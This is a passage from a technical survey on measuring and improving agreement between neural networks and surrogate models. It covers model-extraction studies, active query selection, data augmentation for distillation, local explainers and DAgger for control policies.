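Halving the distance between two images is a good way to find a class boundary, but the image halfway between a 3 and a 7 is a blend of both. The people who labelled images for Baum and Lang in 1992 could not recognise a character in many of them. The network was not specifically trained to classify such blends well, so a small surrogate that uses one of its few tests to match the network on them may lose fidelity on inputs that actually occur.

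Active sampling makes this more likely, because surrogates that fit the same data tend to disagree away from it. In the thermometer example, the two trees in the committee differ on half the square, so querying only where they differ finds disagreements twice as often as independent draws do. But the thermometers' readings are more than 0.1 apart in 98% of that half, compared with 81% of independent draws.

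A common remedy is to multiply an input's score by an estimate of how often such inputs occur. TREPAN does this for whole leaves when it multiplies a leaf's reach by its rate of disagreement with the network. Some knowledge of the distribution is necessary because, as Wang and Dughmi note, a learner without any can't rule out that all the inputs that matter are ones it hasn't queried. But an estimate based only on the training data suppresses queries about broken thermometers, just as a realistic input model does.

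## What has copying networks through queries shown about agreement?

Companies often sell access to a neural network by the query and keep the network secret. A customer who fits a copy to the answers can stop paying, so computer security researchers study how good such copies can get, a topic they call model extraction. Their experiments also show how fidelity depends on the choice and number of queries. The copy is usually another network, often of the same design as the target, so it is rarely too simple to match the target. When the two disagree on an input, the likely cause is that the queries did not provide enough information to determine the target's answer there.

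### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three goals for a copy: accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence. The first two mean the same as they do for a surrogate. A functionally equivalent copy matches the target on every possible input, so it has perfect fidelity on every distribution.

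Functional equivalence can be impractical to achieve even for small networks. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks that output zero almost everywhere, so a copier may have to search the whole input space to find where the output is nonzero. With 12 units in a layer and features that take 256 values, as image pixels do, this can take on the order of $256^4$ queries, or four billion. Other methods work out a small ReLU network's weights directly instead of learning from examples.

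Many extraction papers report only accuracy, but a copy's accuracy also limits how high or low its fidelity can be. Where the target is right, the copy matches it if and only if the copy is also right. If the target is wrong on a share $e$ of the test data, the copy's fidelity and accuracy on that data can therefore differ by at most $e$. In the study by Jagielski and colleagues, one target was wrong on 4.25% of test images, and a copy with 88.0% accuracy had 88.8% fidelity. This bound applies only to inputs whose correct outputs are known, so it can't be used for random noise.

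### Where the queries come from

Researchers have tried most sources of queries on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The simplest source is natural images from other datasets. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes a method called Knockoff Nets, in which the copier knows neither the target's training data nor its purpose, and queries the target with photographs from the public ImageNet collection. *Black-Box Ripper* (2020) tested this method on CIFAR-10 with no limit on queries, and the copies' accuracy ranged from 36.4% to 74.5% across four settings. Copies trained on images from a generator did better, at 69.9% to 79.0%.

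Papernot and colleagues introduced a method that starts from a few real images and alters them. Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, ran it with 100 images, ten per class. After each round of training, the method makes a new image $x'$ from every image $x$ it has:

$$x'=x+\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(g(x),f(x))\big)$$

Here $L$ measures the gap between the copy $g$'s output and the target $f$'s answer. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction to change each pixel to widen that gap, and $\lambda$ is the step size. The new images therefore lie where the copy's output is changing. Each round doubles the collection, which reaches 102,400 queries after ten rounds.

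Active methods choose their queries from a public collection instead. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) used 100,000 ImageNet images, and the same group developed the approach further under the name ActiveThief. *Marich* (2023) also selects queries from public data as it builds its copies, which had 56–86% accuracy on the targets' private data after 959 to 8,429 queries.

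Some copiers start with no images and train a generator to produce queries. *D-ADD* (2025) explains that some methods reward the generator for images on which copy and target disagree most. This is the direct search for disagreement from the previous section, but it needs a great many queries. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations, cites a run with 20 million.

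The table compares copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers, all measured on CIFAR-10 test images.

| Source of queries | Number of queries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own training images, without labels (Jagielski and colleagues) | 4,000 | 87.4% fidelity |
| ImageNet, chosen actively (Pal and colleagues) | 30,000 | 78.4% fidelity |
| ImageNet, chosen at random (Pal and colleagues) | 30,000 | 76.8% fidelity |
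| Altered versions of 100 training images (Moshruba and Parsa) | 102,400 | 24.4% fidelity |
| Uniform noise (Pal and colleagues) | 100,000 | 10.6% fidelity |
| Generator without data (cited by Oksuz and colleagues) | 20 million | 81.1% accuracy |

The copied networks differ, and some returned class probabilities while others returned only the top class, so small differences in agreement mean little. Large differences correspond to how closely the queries resemble the test images. For example, querying with 4,000 images from a collection similar to the test images produced higher agreement than querying with 30,000 from another collection.

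A copy trained on uniform noise agreed with the target no more often than always guessing the same class would. Pal and colleagues found that the target put most of the noise into a few classes, most often "frog", so its answers gave almost no information about the other classes. The altered images probably failed because all 102,400 were made from the same 100 photographs. The same method reached 96.1% fidelity on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, which vary much less than photographs.

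Unlabelled images can also replace some queries. Jagielski and colleagues trained a copy on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images but queried the target on only 250. They used a training method called MixMatch, which guessed labels for the rest, and the copy reached 88.8% fidelity, compared with 53.6% for ordinary training with the same number of queries. With 4,000 queries, MixMatch reached 94.0%.

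These figures probably overstate how well an interpretable surrogate could do. Knockoff Nets, for example, starts from a public network already trained to recognise images, but a decision tree has no such pretraining.

### Does active selection beat random selection?

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues point out in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) that model extraction closely resembles active learning with query synthesis, in which the learner creates its own queries. If such a learner can fit a type of model with $q$ queries, a copier can use that learner to extract a model of that type with $q$ queries.

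Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested this on linear classifiers with up to 64 features. With both weight vectors scaled to length 1, 900 queries were enough to bring the copy's vector within $10^{-4}$ of the target's. Two classifiers that close disagree on about 3 in 100,000 inputs when the inputs are spread evenly in all directions. This took about 14 queries per feature, close to the roughly 13 halvings needed to shrink an interval from 1 to $10^{-4}$. But an exact match was possible because the copy and the target were both linear. They also extracted trees, random forests and another standard type of classifier, but not deep networks.

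Pal and colleagues compare random and active selection for deep networks, using the same pool of 100,000 images for both. Their best strategy first finds images that the copy would classify differently after a small change. It then picks those on which the copy's outputs differ most from its outputs on images already used. The table shows fidelity on each target's own test data. Fashion-MNIST contains small grey images of clothing, and GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs.

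| Target | 10,000 random | 10,000 chosen | 30,000 random | 30,000 chosen | All 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.6% | 95.4% | 97.4% | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62.4% | 73.5% | 71.6% | 83.4% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.8% | 61.5% | 76.8% | 78.4% | 81.6% |
| GTSRB | 67.7% | 70.8% | 83.8% | 86.7% | 91.4% |

Pal and colleagues tried five query budgets between 10,000 and 30,000 on four targets, and this strategy beat random selection in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The average gain was 12 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and 1.8 points on the other three targets. On Fashion-MNIST, 10,000 chosen images did better than 30,000 random ones. Some of the smaller gains could be chance, because the scores have no margins of error and the strategy's own score on Fashion-MNIST fell from 83.2% to 80.8% when the budget rose from 20,000 to 25,000. Plain uncertainty sampling lost to random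 selection in 6 of the 20 comparisons.

Active selection thus usually helps, but on most of these targets it matters less than the choice of pool. It can also matter less than whether the target returns class probabilities or only the top class. With 10,000 queries and the best strategy for each target, getting probabilities raised fidelity from 64.2% to 77.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.7% to 86.9% on GTSRB, about as much as tripling the number of chosen queries. Anyone who owns the target network can read off these probabilities without extra queries.

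*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) questions some of the more striking claims about extraction by comparing it with active learning. If one or two thousand queries were enough to copy a network, active learners should be able to train one with equally few labels, but their results are less impressive. The paper concludes that the reported successes are mostly due to the data the copier already had. This explanation fits the CIFAR-10 results and Arzamasov and colleagues' finding that real unlabelled inputs helped their trees more than generated ones.

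### Training twice on the same answers

Even with the right data, training a copy involves chance, because the weights start at random values and the training examples come in a random order. To measure the effect of this randomness, Jagielski and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST to train multiple copies on the same set of the target's answers. They then checked how often the copies agreed on test images, adversarial images (test images altered slightly to mislead the target) and uniform noise.

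| Inputs | Different start and order | Same start and order |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Adversarial images | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Uniform noise | 60.2% | 65.7% |

Fixing both the starting weights and the order did not make the copies identical, because calculations on graphics processors are not perfectly repeatable.

When two copies disagree on an input, at least one of them differs from the target. Copies that agree on 60.2% of uniform noise inputs therefore match the target on at most 80.1% of them, on average. The same reasoning gives a limit of 96.7% for test images. Jagielski and colleagues put the practical limit on test images lower, at about 93.4%, even for someone with the target's exact training set. This lower limit is reasonable if the target came from one more such training run.

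Fidelity can exceed 93.4%, though, as on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where a copy reached 97.6% with 4,000 queries. The 93.4% limit also applies only to a fixed set of answers. Where the copies disagree on an input, the answers so far do not determine the output, and query by committee would query those inputs next.

A tree learner with no random steps returns the same tree every time. If another tree fits the answers equally well, as in the thermometer example, this hides the problem without solving it.

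### How far agreement falls away from the test data

Moshruba and Parsa measured fidelity on both test images and uniform noise. The scores below are for the copies they made of ordinary networks using Papernot's method and the full 102,400 queries.

| Target | Test images | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.1% | 60.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 77.5% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 24.4% | 65.4% |

On MNIST, fidelity falls by 36 points away from the test data. On CIFAR-10 it rises, and a copy that disagrees with the target on most photographs matches it on nearly two thirds of the noise. The copy may still have learned nothing useful about noise. If the target puts 65% of the noise into one class, a copy that always outputs that class for noise scores 65%. Pal and colleagues saw one class dominate like this, but Moshruba and Parsa do not report how often their targets chose each class. Fidelity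 on artificial inputs is hard to interpret without the score of such a constant guess for comparison.

The noise is also an extreme test. Moshruba and Parsa drew every pixel value from between −1 and 1, but real MNIST and Fashion-MNIST pixels lie between 0 and 1, so about half of the values could never occur in a real image. Scores on noise varied by up to 18 points between runs. Neither study measured fidelity on realistic images from a different source, which would be closer to the input shifts that occur when a surrogate is used.

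With few features and a target made of simple rules, the gap between fidelity on test data and fidelity across the input space can almost disappear. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) copied trees and random forests by querying them for counterfactuals. A counterfactual is the input nearest to the queried one that gets a different output from the target, so it reveals a point on a boundary. They measured fidelity on test data and on 3,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space, and saw the same trends in both.

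On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, their algorithm recovered forests exactly with about 74 to 148 queries. Earlier methods with 3,000 queries reached at least 98% agreement on test data and 99% on uniform inputs. But COMPAS has only five features, three yes-or-no and two with a limited set of values, so the test data can cover much of the input space. The copies were also forests, like the targets. In the worst case, the number of queries their algorithm needs grows as $(n/p)^p$, where $n$ is the number of thresholds and $p$ is the number of features they are spread over. This figure is 100,000 for fifty thresholds on five features and ten billion for a hundred thresholds on ten features.

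### Fidelity curves and targets that change their answers

Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries rather than giving only a final score. They also warn that high fidelity on test data may not reflect branches of a tree that no test input reaches. For claims of recovering the whole function, they cite the uniform inputs used by Khouna and colleagues as a better check. Theory cannot yet replace such measurements. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that current frameworks cannot quantify the fundamental limits of copying.

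Moshruba and Parsa plot such curves. On MNIST, a copy of the ordinary network agreed with it on about 72% of test images after the first 100 queries and 90% after 800. The remaining 101,600 queries raised this to 96%.

They also copied spiking networks, which convert each pixel into random pulses, so the same image can get different answers on different tries. No copy can match a single answer more often than the target gives its most likely one. If $p_c(x)$ is the probability that the target answers $c$ for input $x$, the highest possible fidelity is

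$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\max_c p_c(x)\big].$$

For the spiking network trained on MNIST, the possible agreement was 99.7% on test images but only 63.6% on uniform noise. The copies matched 37.8% of its answers on noise, which is 59.5% of the possible agreement and close to the 60.0% for the ordinary network.

Random answers can also make extra queries harmful. On test images, the copy's fidelity to the spiking network peaked at 89.6% after 12,800 queries, then fell to 85.9%. Moshruba and Parsa suggest that the altered images had become less like real digits, that the network's answers are less consistent on such images, and that these noisy answers had built up in the copy's training data. When they queried each image five times and kept the most common answer, the late decline disappeared, but the final fidelity on test images was still about 90%.

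## Does adding shifted or artificial inputs widen agreement?

Many methods choose the extra inputs before fitting the surrogate. They alter real examples, blend them or take images from an unrelated dataset, then query the target network on the results. These inputs help most when they are fairly close to real ones. Training on more distant inputs can help a surrogate match the network in new regions, but it often lowers a small surrogate's fidelity on the original data.

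### Swapping values between neighbours

One of the oldest recipes, MUNGE, dates from 2006, when Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil used it to compress large ensembles into small neural networks. Bodensteiner (2020), in *Knowledge distillation*, sets out its steps:

1. Find each training example's nearest neighbour.
2. Go through the examples and, with probability $p$ for each feature, swap the example's value with its neighbour's.
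3. If the feature is numerical, don't swap exactly. Draw each new value from a bell curve centred on the other example's value. If the two values are $a$ and $b$, the curve's standard deviation is $|a-b|/s$, where $s$ is a constant.
4. Save the altered dataset, return to the original one and repeat until there are enough inputs.

Suppose the nearest neighbour of a 62-year-old smoker with a blood pressure of 150 is a 58-year-old non-smoker with a blood pressure of 142. If MUNGE swaps age and smoking and $s$ is 2, the first patient becomes a non-smoker of about 58, give or take two years, and keeps the blood pressure of 150. The result is a plausible mixture of two similar people. Each round starts again from the original data, so repeated swaps don't make the inputs drift away from it.

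Bodensteiner tested MUNGE on 19 two-class tasks, with neural networks imitating tree ensembles and other standard classifiers. On 17 tasks, with 100,000 inputs per task, the networks' error rates were within one percentage point of those of the classifiers they imitated. The two models' probabilities for the same input differed by less than 0.05 on average on 14 tasks.

Increasing the number of inputs from 10,000 to 50,000 lowered the error rate on 18 of the 19 tasks, typically by about 5 percentage points. Increasing it from 500,000 to a million lowered the error rate on ten tasks and raised it on nine, never by more than a percentage point. Bodensteiner had tuned the networks' settings for 100,000 inputs, which may have put the other sizes at a disadvantage.

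*Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation* (Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues, 2020) compared MUNGE with generative input models on 30 datasets. The paper's own method also starts from a real row, then redraws each feature in turn from an estimate of its distribution given all the others. Each further round moves the row further from the original. On two-class tasks, the selected models averaged 82.9% accuracy without extra inputs and 83.7% with MUNGE. With the new method, they averaged 84.2% after one round, 84.0% after five and 83.7% after ten.

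One round also beat ten on the other two kinds of task, regression and multiclass classification. Fakoor and colleagues attribute the decline to errors in the estimated distributions, whose effect grows as rounds are added. Their bound on disagreement, like that of Qin and colleagues, includes a penalty for the gap between the artificial and real distributions.

### Which recipes leave the training data?

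Staying close to real examples also limits what we can learn from the queries. The thermometer example illustrates this again, with the single test $x_1>0.5$ as the surrogate. The table compares four recipes that start from 100 training examples spread evenly along the diagonal.

| Recipe | Gap between the two readings | Disagreements per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Average two random examples (mixup) | none | 0 |
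| MUNGE | about 0.01 or less | fewer than 5 |
| Add noise to each reading (standard deviation 0.1) | about 0.1 | about 56 |
| Take each reading from a different random example | about 0.33 | 250 |

Mixup replaces two examples $x$ and $x'$ with the weighted average $\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x'$, where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Averages of points on a line stay on the line, so no number of mixup inputs will reveal a disagreement here. Photographs are different, because a blend of two photographs does not look like another photograph. The last recipe has an image counterpart, CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another.

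### Why extra inputs did not make networks match

The most detailed evidence on these recipes comes from distillation, which trains one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the target). The student is often as large as the target, so it could match the target exactly if training found the right weights.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) began with an easy case in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* They trained a small network on 200 handwritten digits, then trained a student with the same architecture on the first network's answers for up to about 758,000 images of digits and letters. The two networks agreed on over 99% of test images.

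They then tried a 56-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Adding generated images raised the agreement of an identical student, but it stayed below 80% on test images. With a group of five such networks as the target, flipping and shifting the training images gave 84.5% agreement. Adding mixup raised this to 86%, the best result of any recipe. Mixing in random noise or photographs of house numbers made the student worse than the baseline.

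Even the 86% agreement is partly due to how often both models are right. Stanton and colleagues also trained students to imitate a different target, and those students often agreed with the first target nearly as much as its own students did. The same control would be useful when measuring a surrogate's fidelity.

Part of the problem was that the students failed to match the target even on their training inputs. With 50,000 generated images, a student with the same architecture as the target agreed with it on 95% of the training inputs. When Stanton and colleagues combined rotations, vertical flips and colour changes, agreement on the altered training images fell to 60%. That combination still gave better agreement on ordinary test images than some milder changes did.

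A separate experiment showed that a solution existed but training failed to find it. A 20-layer student agreed with a target of the same architecture on 79% of its training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Agreement reached nearly 100% when the student's starting weights were a mixture of 37.5% the target's final weights and the rest random, but not when the target's share was 25% or less.

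A surrogate may disagree with the network because data is missing, because the surrogate is too simple, or because the fitting procedure misses a good match. Greedy tree learners also have this last problem when they stop too early.

### Longer training and a single photograph

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, got much closer to the target's accuracy by training for far longer. They also always gave the student and the target exactly the same altered image. A common shortcut is to query the target once per photograph and reuse the answer for every crop the student sees. The student then learns the target's answer to a different input, and in these experiments it was less accurate.

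On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, the target had 83.0% accuracy. A much smaller student trained on identical crops and mixup blends reached 80.3% after 300 passes and 82.3% after 9,600. On a dataset of only 1,020 flower photographs, the student trained for up to a million passes without overfitting. A more powerful training algorithm took 1,200 passes to reach the accuracy that the usual one reached in 4,800, which supports Stanton and colleagues' view that optimization is a large part of the difficulty.

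The approach takes about 12 billion queries, because each of its 9,600 passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images uses new crops and blends. That may be feasible for the target network's owner, but hardly for a customer who pays for each query.

Beyer and colleagues report only accuracy, which doesn't determine fidelity. A student with 82.3% accuracy and a target with 83.0% could agree on anywhere from 65% to 99% of the test images. Their results therefore don't contradict those of Stanton and colleagues, who found large differences between models of similar accuracy.

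The experiments also used images from other domains. A student trained only on photographs of food, labelled by a network that recognises pet breeds, classified pets with about 30% accuracy, whereas guessing among the 37 breeds would give about 3%. ImageNet photographs, some of which show animals, worked about as well as the pet photographs but could require longer training.

Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, made every training input from one photograph by repeatedly cropping, rotating, shearing and recolouring it. They then queried the target network on the resulting images. On CIFAR-10, the student reached 94.1% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for a student trained on the real images. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 73.8% and 78.1%.

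The choice of photograph mattered a great deal. The table shows the accuracy of a smaller student for five source images.

| Source image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 93.3% | 66.1% |
| City | 93.1% | 64.9% |
| Bridge | 92.2% | 57.9% |
| Space telescope image | 88.2% | 39.7% |
| Random noise | 69.3% | 19.5% |

A crowded picture contains many textures and shapes, which presumably prompt a wider range of answers from the target. The student also did better with CutMix than with mixup, scoring 64.3% versus 58.2% on CIFAR-100 when flips were the only other alteration. Asano and Saeed suggest that mixup is suited to filling gaps between real examples, whereas their student had to extrapolate to photographs unlike anything it had seen.

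These three studies are consistent. Artificial inputs can supply much of what a student needs if they are varied and share features with the inputs that matter, but the student may need very long training to use them. Unrelated inputs provide some information, but they help less when real inputs are available.

However, all three studies measured their students' agreement or accuracy only on ordinary test data, so they don't show how far agreement extends beyond it. The closest evidence is the 60% agreement on rotated, flipped and recoloured images, which shows that a student can train on shifted inputs and still disagree with the target on many of them. Stanton and colleagues don't report agreement on those images for a student trained without them, so the gain from training on them is unknown.

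More recent studies have not filled this gap. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again found that test fidelity fell short of 100%, and that students closer to the target gained more from distillation when data were scarce. On reasoning tasks, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between a student's agreement with its target and its performance. Neither is about distribution shift. In 2026, Kodavanti and colleagues tested their rules on extreme medical cases but reported only accuracy. Eshbaugh measured fidelity on shifted housing data but did not add queries there.

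### What a small surrogate gives up

Even among distillation students, which have thousands or millions of weights, smaller ones depended more on real data in some comparisons. When Asano and Saeed replaced the real CIFAR-100 images with a single photograph, a student as large as its target lost about 4 percentage points. A 16-layer student with a 40-layer target lost 8 points, and a 20-layer student with a 56-layer target lost 15. Size doesn't fully explain these losses, because a 16-layer student of another design lost 13 points with a 19-layer target.

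We can work out the conflict exactly for a tree with one test. Suppose a network turns on a fan when $x+0.2z>0.6$, where $x$ is the temperature on a scale from 0 to 1, and $z$ is 1 on humid days and 0 on dry ones. The fan comes on above a temperature of 0.6 on dry days and 0.4 on humid days. All the old data come from dry days, which are mostly cool, with temperature density $2(1-x)$. The shifted inputs are humid days, which are mostly warm, with temperature density $2x$.

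The tree turns on the fan when the temperature is above a single threshold $c$. If $c$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, the tree is wrong on dry days with temperatures from $c$ to 0.6 and on humid days with temperatures from 0.4 to $c$. If a share $w$ of the queries describe humid days, the overall rate of disagreement is

$$(1-w)\big[(1-c)^2-0.16\big]+w\big[c^2-0.16\big].$$

This is lowest at $c=1-w$, as long as that lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that range, the best threshold is the nearer end.

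| Humid days among the queries | Best threshold | Fidelity on dry days | Fidelity on humid days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40% | 0.60 | 100% | 80% |
| 45% | 0.55 | 96% | 86% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 91% | 91% |
| 55% | 0.45 | 86% | 96% |
| 60–100% | 0.40 | 80% | 100% |

Humid days don't change the tree until they make up 40% of the queries. Between 40% and 60%, adding more of them makes the tree agree with the network more often on humid days but less often on dry ones. Beyond 60%, adding more brings no further gain. A tree that tested humidity instead of temperature would match the network on only 84% of humid days and 84% of dry days.

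The best mix depends on what the surrogate is for. If humid days will be rare, a tree with a threshold of 0.6 is the most faithful on average. If the user wants the lower of the two scores to be as high as possible, half the queries should describe humid days.

A tree with three tests avoids the choice and matches the network everywhere. It tests humidity first, then compares the temperature with 0.6 on dry days and 0.4 on humid ones. The old data alone could not have produced this tree, because they include no humid days. But if five yes-or-no features each moved the threshold by a different amount, there could be 32 separate thresholds, and a tree built the same way would need 31 tests to tell the cases apart and 32 more for the temperature. A linear rule could still express the whole network in one line, so a different kind of surrogate may be better than a larger tree.

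### Sampling for a surrogate of one prediction

Local surrogates avoid part of this conflict because each has to match the target only near one input. The choice of artificial inputs determines what counts as near. LIME, a popular local method, draws inputs from across the whole dataset's range, gives more weight to those near the input of interest, and fits a linear model to the target's outputs.

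Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, show that LIME's linear models can match the target's overall decision boundary but miss its local shape. Their method searches outward from the input until the target's output changes, then draws samples evenly from a small sphere around that point. They scored each surrogate on inputs close to the one it was meant to explain. On a credit dataset, the average score was 0.67 for LIME, 0.70 for LIME with more weight on nearby inputs, and 0.85 for the new method. On a cancer dataset, the scores were 0.86, 0.87 and 0.96. Changing where the samples were drawn raised the scores much more than reweighting them did. The test inputs were also drawn evenly from a small sphere, which may have favoured the new method.

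LIME usually covers patches of an image with their average colour, which produces pictures unlike any photograph. In *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022) instead blurred the patches, added noise to them or changed their contrast. They compared the explanations for a clear photograph with those for a distorted version of it. With LIME's usual measure of distance between images, altering the patches with the same kind of distortion made the two explanations at least as similar as standard LIME did. With a measure based on human vision, the explanations were closer overall, but matching the distortion no longer helped consistently. These comparisons measure how stable the explanations are, and a stable explanation can still describe the network badly.

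Sometimes explaining a prediction creates the shifted inputs. Graph networks classify graphs such as molecules, in which atoms are points and bonds are edges. Many methods explain a prediction by giving each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and lowering as many weights as possible without changing the output. But the target usually learned from graphs whose edges are either present or absent. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a graph that the target classifies correctly in its original form but misclassifies when the important edges have weights of 0.9 and the others 0.3.

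Their method, STORE, trains a surrogate graph network that can handle such inputs. It uses an explanation of the target to pick a fairly large set of important edges. It then gives those edges random high weights and the rest random low ones, and trains the surrogate on both the original and reweighted graphs. The next explanation comes from the surrogate and uses a smaller set of edges. The process runs for at most three rounds. Chen and colleagues report better explanations on five benchmark datasets.

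STORE does not necessarily widen the region of agreement, because the surrogate learns the true label of each reweighted graph rather than the target's prediction. If the target misclassifies a reweighted graph, a surrogate that classifies it correctly will disagree with the target. Chen and colleagues prove that the two networks share the same explanations if both are close to the best possible accuracy and each graph has a single, stable explanation, but the proof does not cover the target's predictions on weighted graphs. To reproduce those predictions, the surrogate would have to train on them, including the wrong ones.

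## How does querying along the surrogate's own path work for control policies?

Choosing shifted inputs in advance requires some idea of what the shift will be. A surrogate controller creates its own shift, because its actions affect which states come next. Suppose a network steers a car and always keeps it within 10 centimetres of the centre of the lane. If a tree fitted to recordings of the network's driving makes one slightly wrong turn, the car may end up 30 centimetres off centre, a position that never appears in the recordings. The tree then outputs the gentle correction that suited the nearest recorded states, and the car drifts further.

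### How errors add up over a run

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compare controllers by $J$, the expected total cost of a run of $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $f$ be the network, $g$ the surrogate, and $\varepsilon$ the share of states on the network's own runs in which the surrogate picks a different action. An earlier result by Ross and Bagnell gives

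$$J(g)\le J(f)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

With an error rate of 0.01 and 200 steps, the bound allows an extra cost of 400, which is uninformative because a run of 200 steps can cost at most 200. The real loss can still be serious. Suppose the network drives at no cost, the tree has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, and any error puts the car in a ditch, where every remaining step costs 1. The average cost is then about 114. The quadratic growth is easier to see at an error rate of 0.0001, where the average cost is about 2 for runs of 200 steps and about 8 for runs of 400.

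A better bound is possible if we measure the error rate on the states that the surrogate itself reaches. Call this rate $\varepsilon_g$, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the network takes over immediately afterwards. Then

$$J(g)\le J(f)+uT\varepsilon_g.$$

To see why, suppose the surrogate controls the first $t$ steps and the network controls the rest. Letting the surrogate control one more step changes at most one action, in a state the surrogate has reached. The change adds at most $u$, and only when the two controllers disagree in that state. Summing over all $T$ steps gives the bound.

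With an error rate of 0.01, 200 steps and a recovery cost $u$ of 2, the extra cost is at most 4. This improvement depends on the network being able to recover from the surrogate's mistakes. If it can't get the car out of the ditch, $u$ can be as high as 200, and the bound is 400 again.

### DAgger, step by step

A surrogate fitted to the network's runs may have a low $\varepsilon$ and a high $\varepsilon_g$. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to lower $\varepsilon_g$ through on-policy querying:

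1. Run the network and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Fit a surrogate to these recordings.
3. Run the surrogate and record the states it reaches.
4. Query the network for its action in each of those states, and add the answers to all the data collected so far.
5. Fit a new surrogate to the whole collection and return to step 3.
6. After a set number of rounds, test all the surrogates and keep the best.

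In the car example, the first surrogate's run adds states 30 centimetres off centre, along with the sharper turns the network would make there. DAgger keeps the older data so that the next surrogate can correct these errors without getting worse at ordinary driving. The network can also take some of the actions in early rounds, so that a poor first surrogate doesn't spend whole runs in states that later surrogates won't reach.

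The guarantee for the best surrogate $\hat g$ is

$$J(\hat g)\le J(f)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1).$$

Here $N$ is the number of rounds, and $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single surrogate of the allowed type could achieve on the states from all the rounds. The last term does not grow with $T$, so the bound in the numerical example is 4 plus a constant. For a small tree, $\varepsilon_N$ may be much higher than 0.01, and more queries can't reduce it below the error of the best tree of that size.

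The theorem requires on the order of $uT$ rounds, which is 400 in the example, with unlimited runs in each. If each round has only a few runs, the corresponding theorem requires on the order of $u^2T^2$ rounds, or 160,000.

In practice, 20 rounds were enough to show a large benefit. Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer a kart in a racing game, with a human as the oracle. When they trained it only on the human's laps, adding more laps did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because the laps were so similar. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

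They also trained a controller for a Super Mario game, using a planning program as the oracle. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings did not show what to do right next to one, and controllers trained on them often got stuck there. DAgger's controllers also reached those positions, but they were then trained on the planner's actions for them and learned to get free. Neither oracle was a neural network, but the procedure only needs the oracle to supply an action for each state.

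### When recordings alone are enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenge the idea that imitation without on-policy queries must suffer a quadratic penalty. They study behaviour cloning, which fits the surrogate only to recordings of the expert, here the network. Their version chooses the surrogate that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. Suppose the network always takes the same action in the same state, and one of $|\Pi|$ candidate surrogates matches it exactly. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the reward lost is then at most

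$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded runs and $R$ is the largest possible total reward. If each of 200 steps can earn up to 1, $R$ is 200, so the bound grows in proportion to the length of the run and not its square. With a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$, about 7,000 recorded runs bring it down to 4.

The proof compares whole runs. The network and the surrogate pass through the same states until their first disagreement, so a run is equally likely to contain a disagreement whichever of them is in control. Recordings of the network are therefore enough to estimate that probability. Foster and colleagues also prove that no on-policy method can improve on this growth with run length for every set of candidates.

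For small trees, however, the assumption that one candidate matches the network exactly usually fails. A tree that disagrees with the network at 1% of steps, independently, has only a 13% chance of matching it throughout a 200-step run. Foster and colleagues account for this in their bound for ordinary cloning, which includes a term of order $RT\varepsilon_0$, where $\varepsilon_0$ is the best candidate's error rate on the network's states. No amount of data removes this term. With $R=T=200$ and $\varepsilon_0=0.01$, it is again 400.

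They do have a guarantee for inexact candidates without the extra factor of $T$, but it uses a much stricter measure of mismatch. For a tree with one fixed action per leaf, this measure is infinite if the network can produce even one run that the tree rules out. Their experiments avoided the problem by giving the imitator the same architecture as the expert. With this setup, longer runs did not significantly increase the loss on a simulated walking task or an Atari game.

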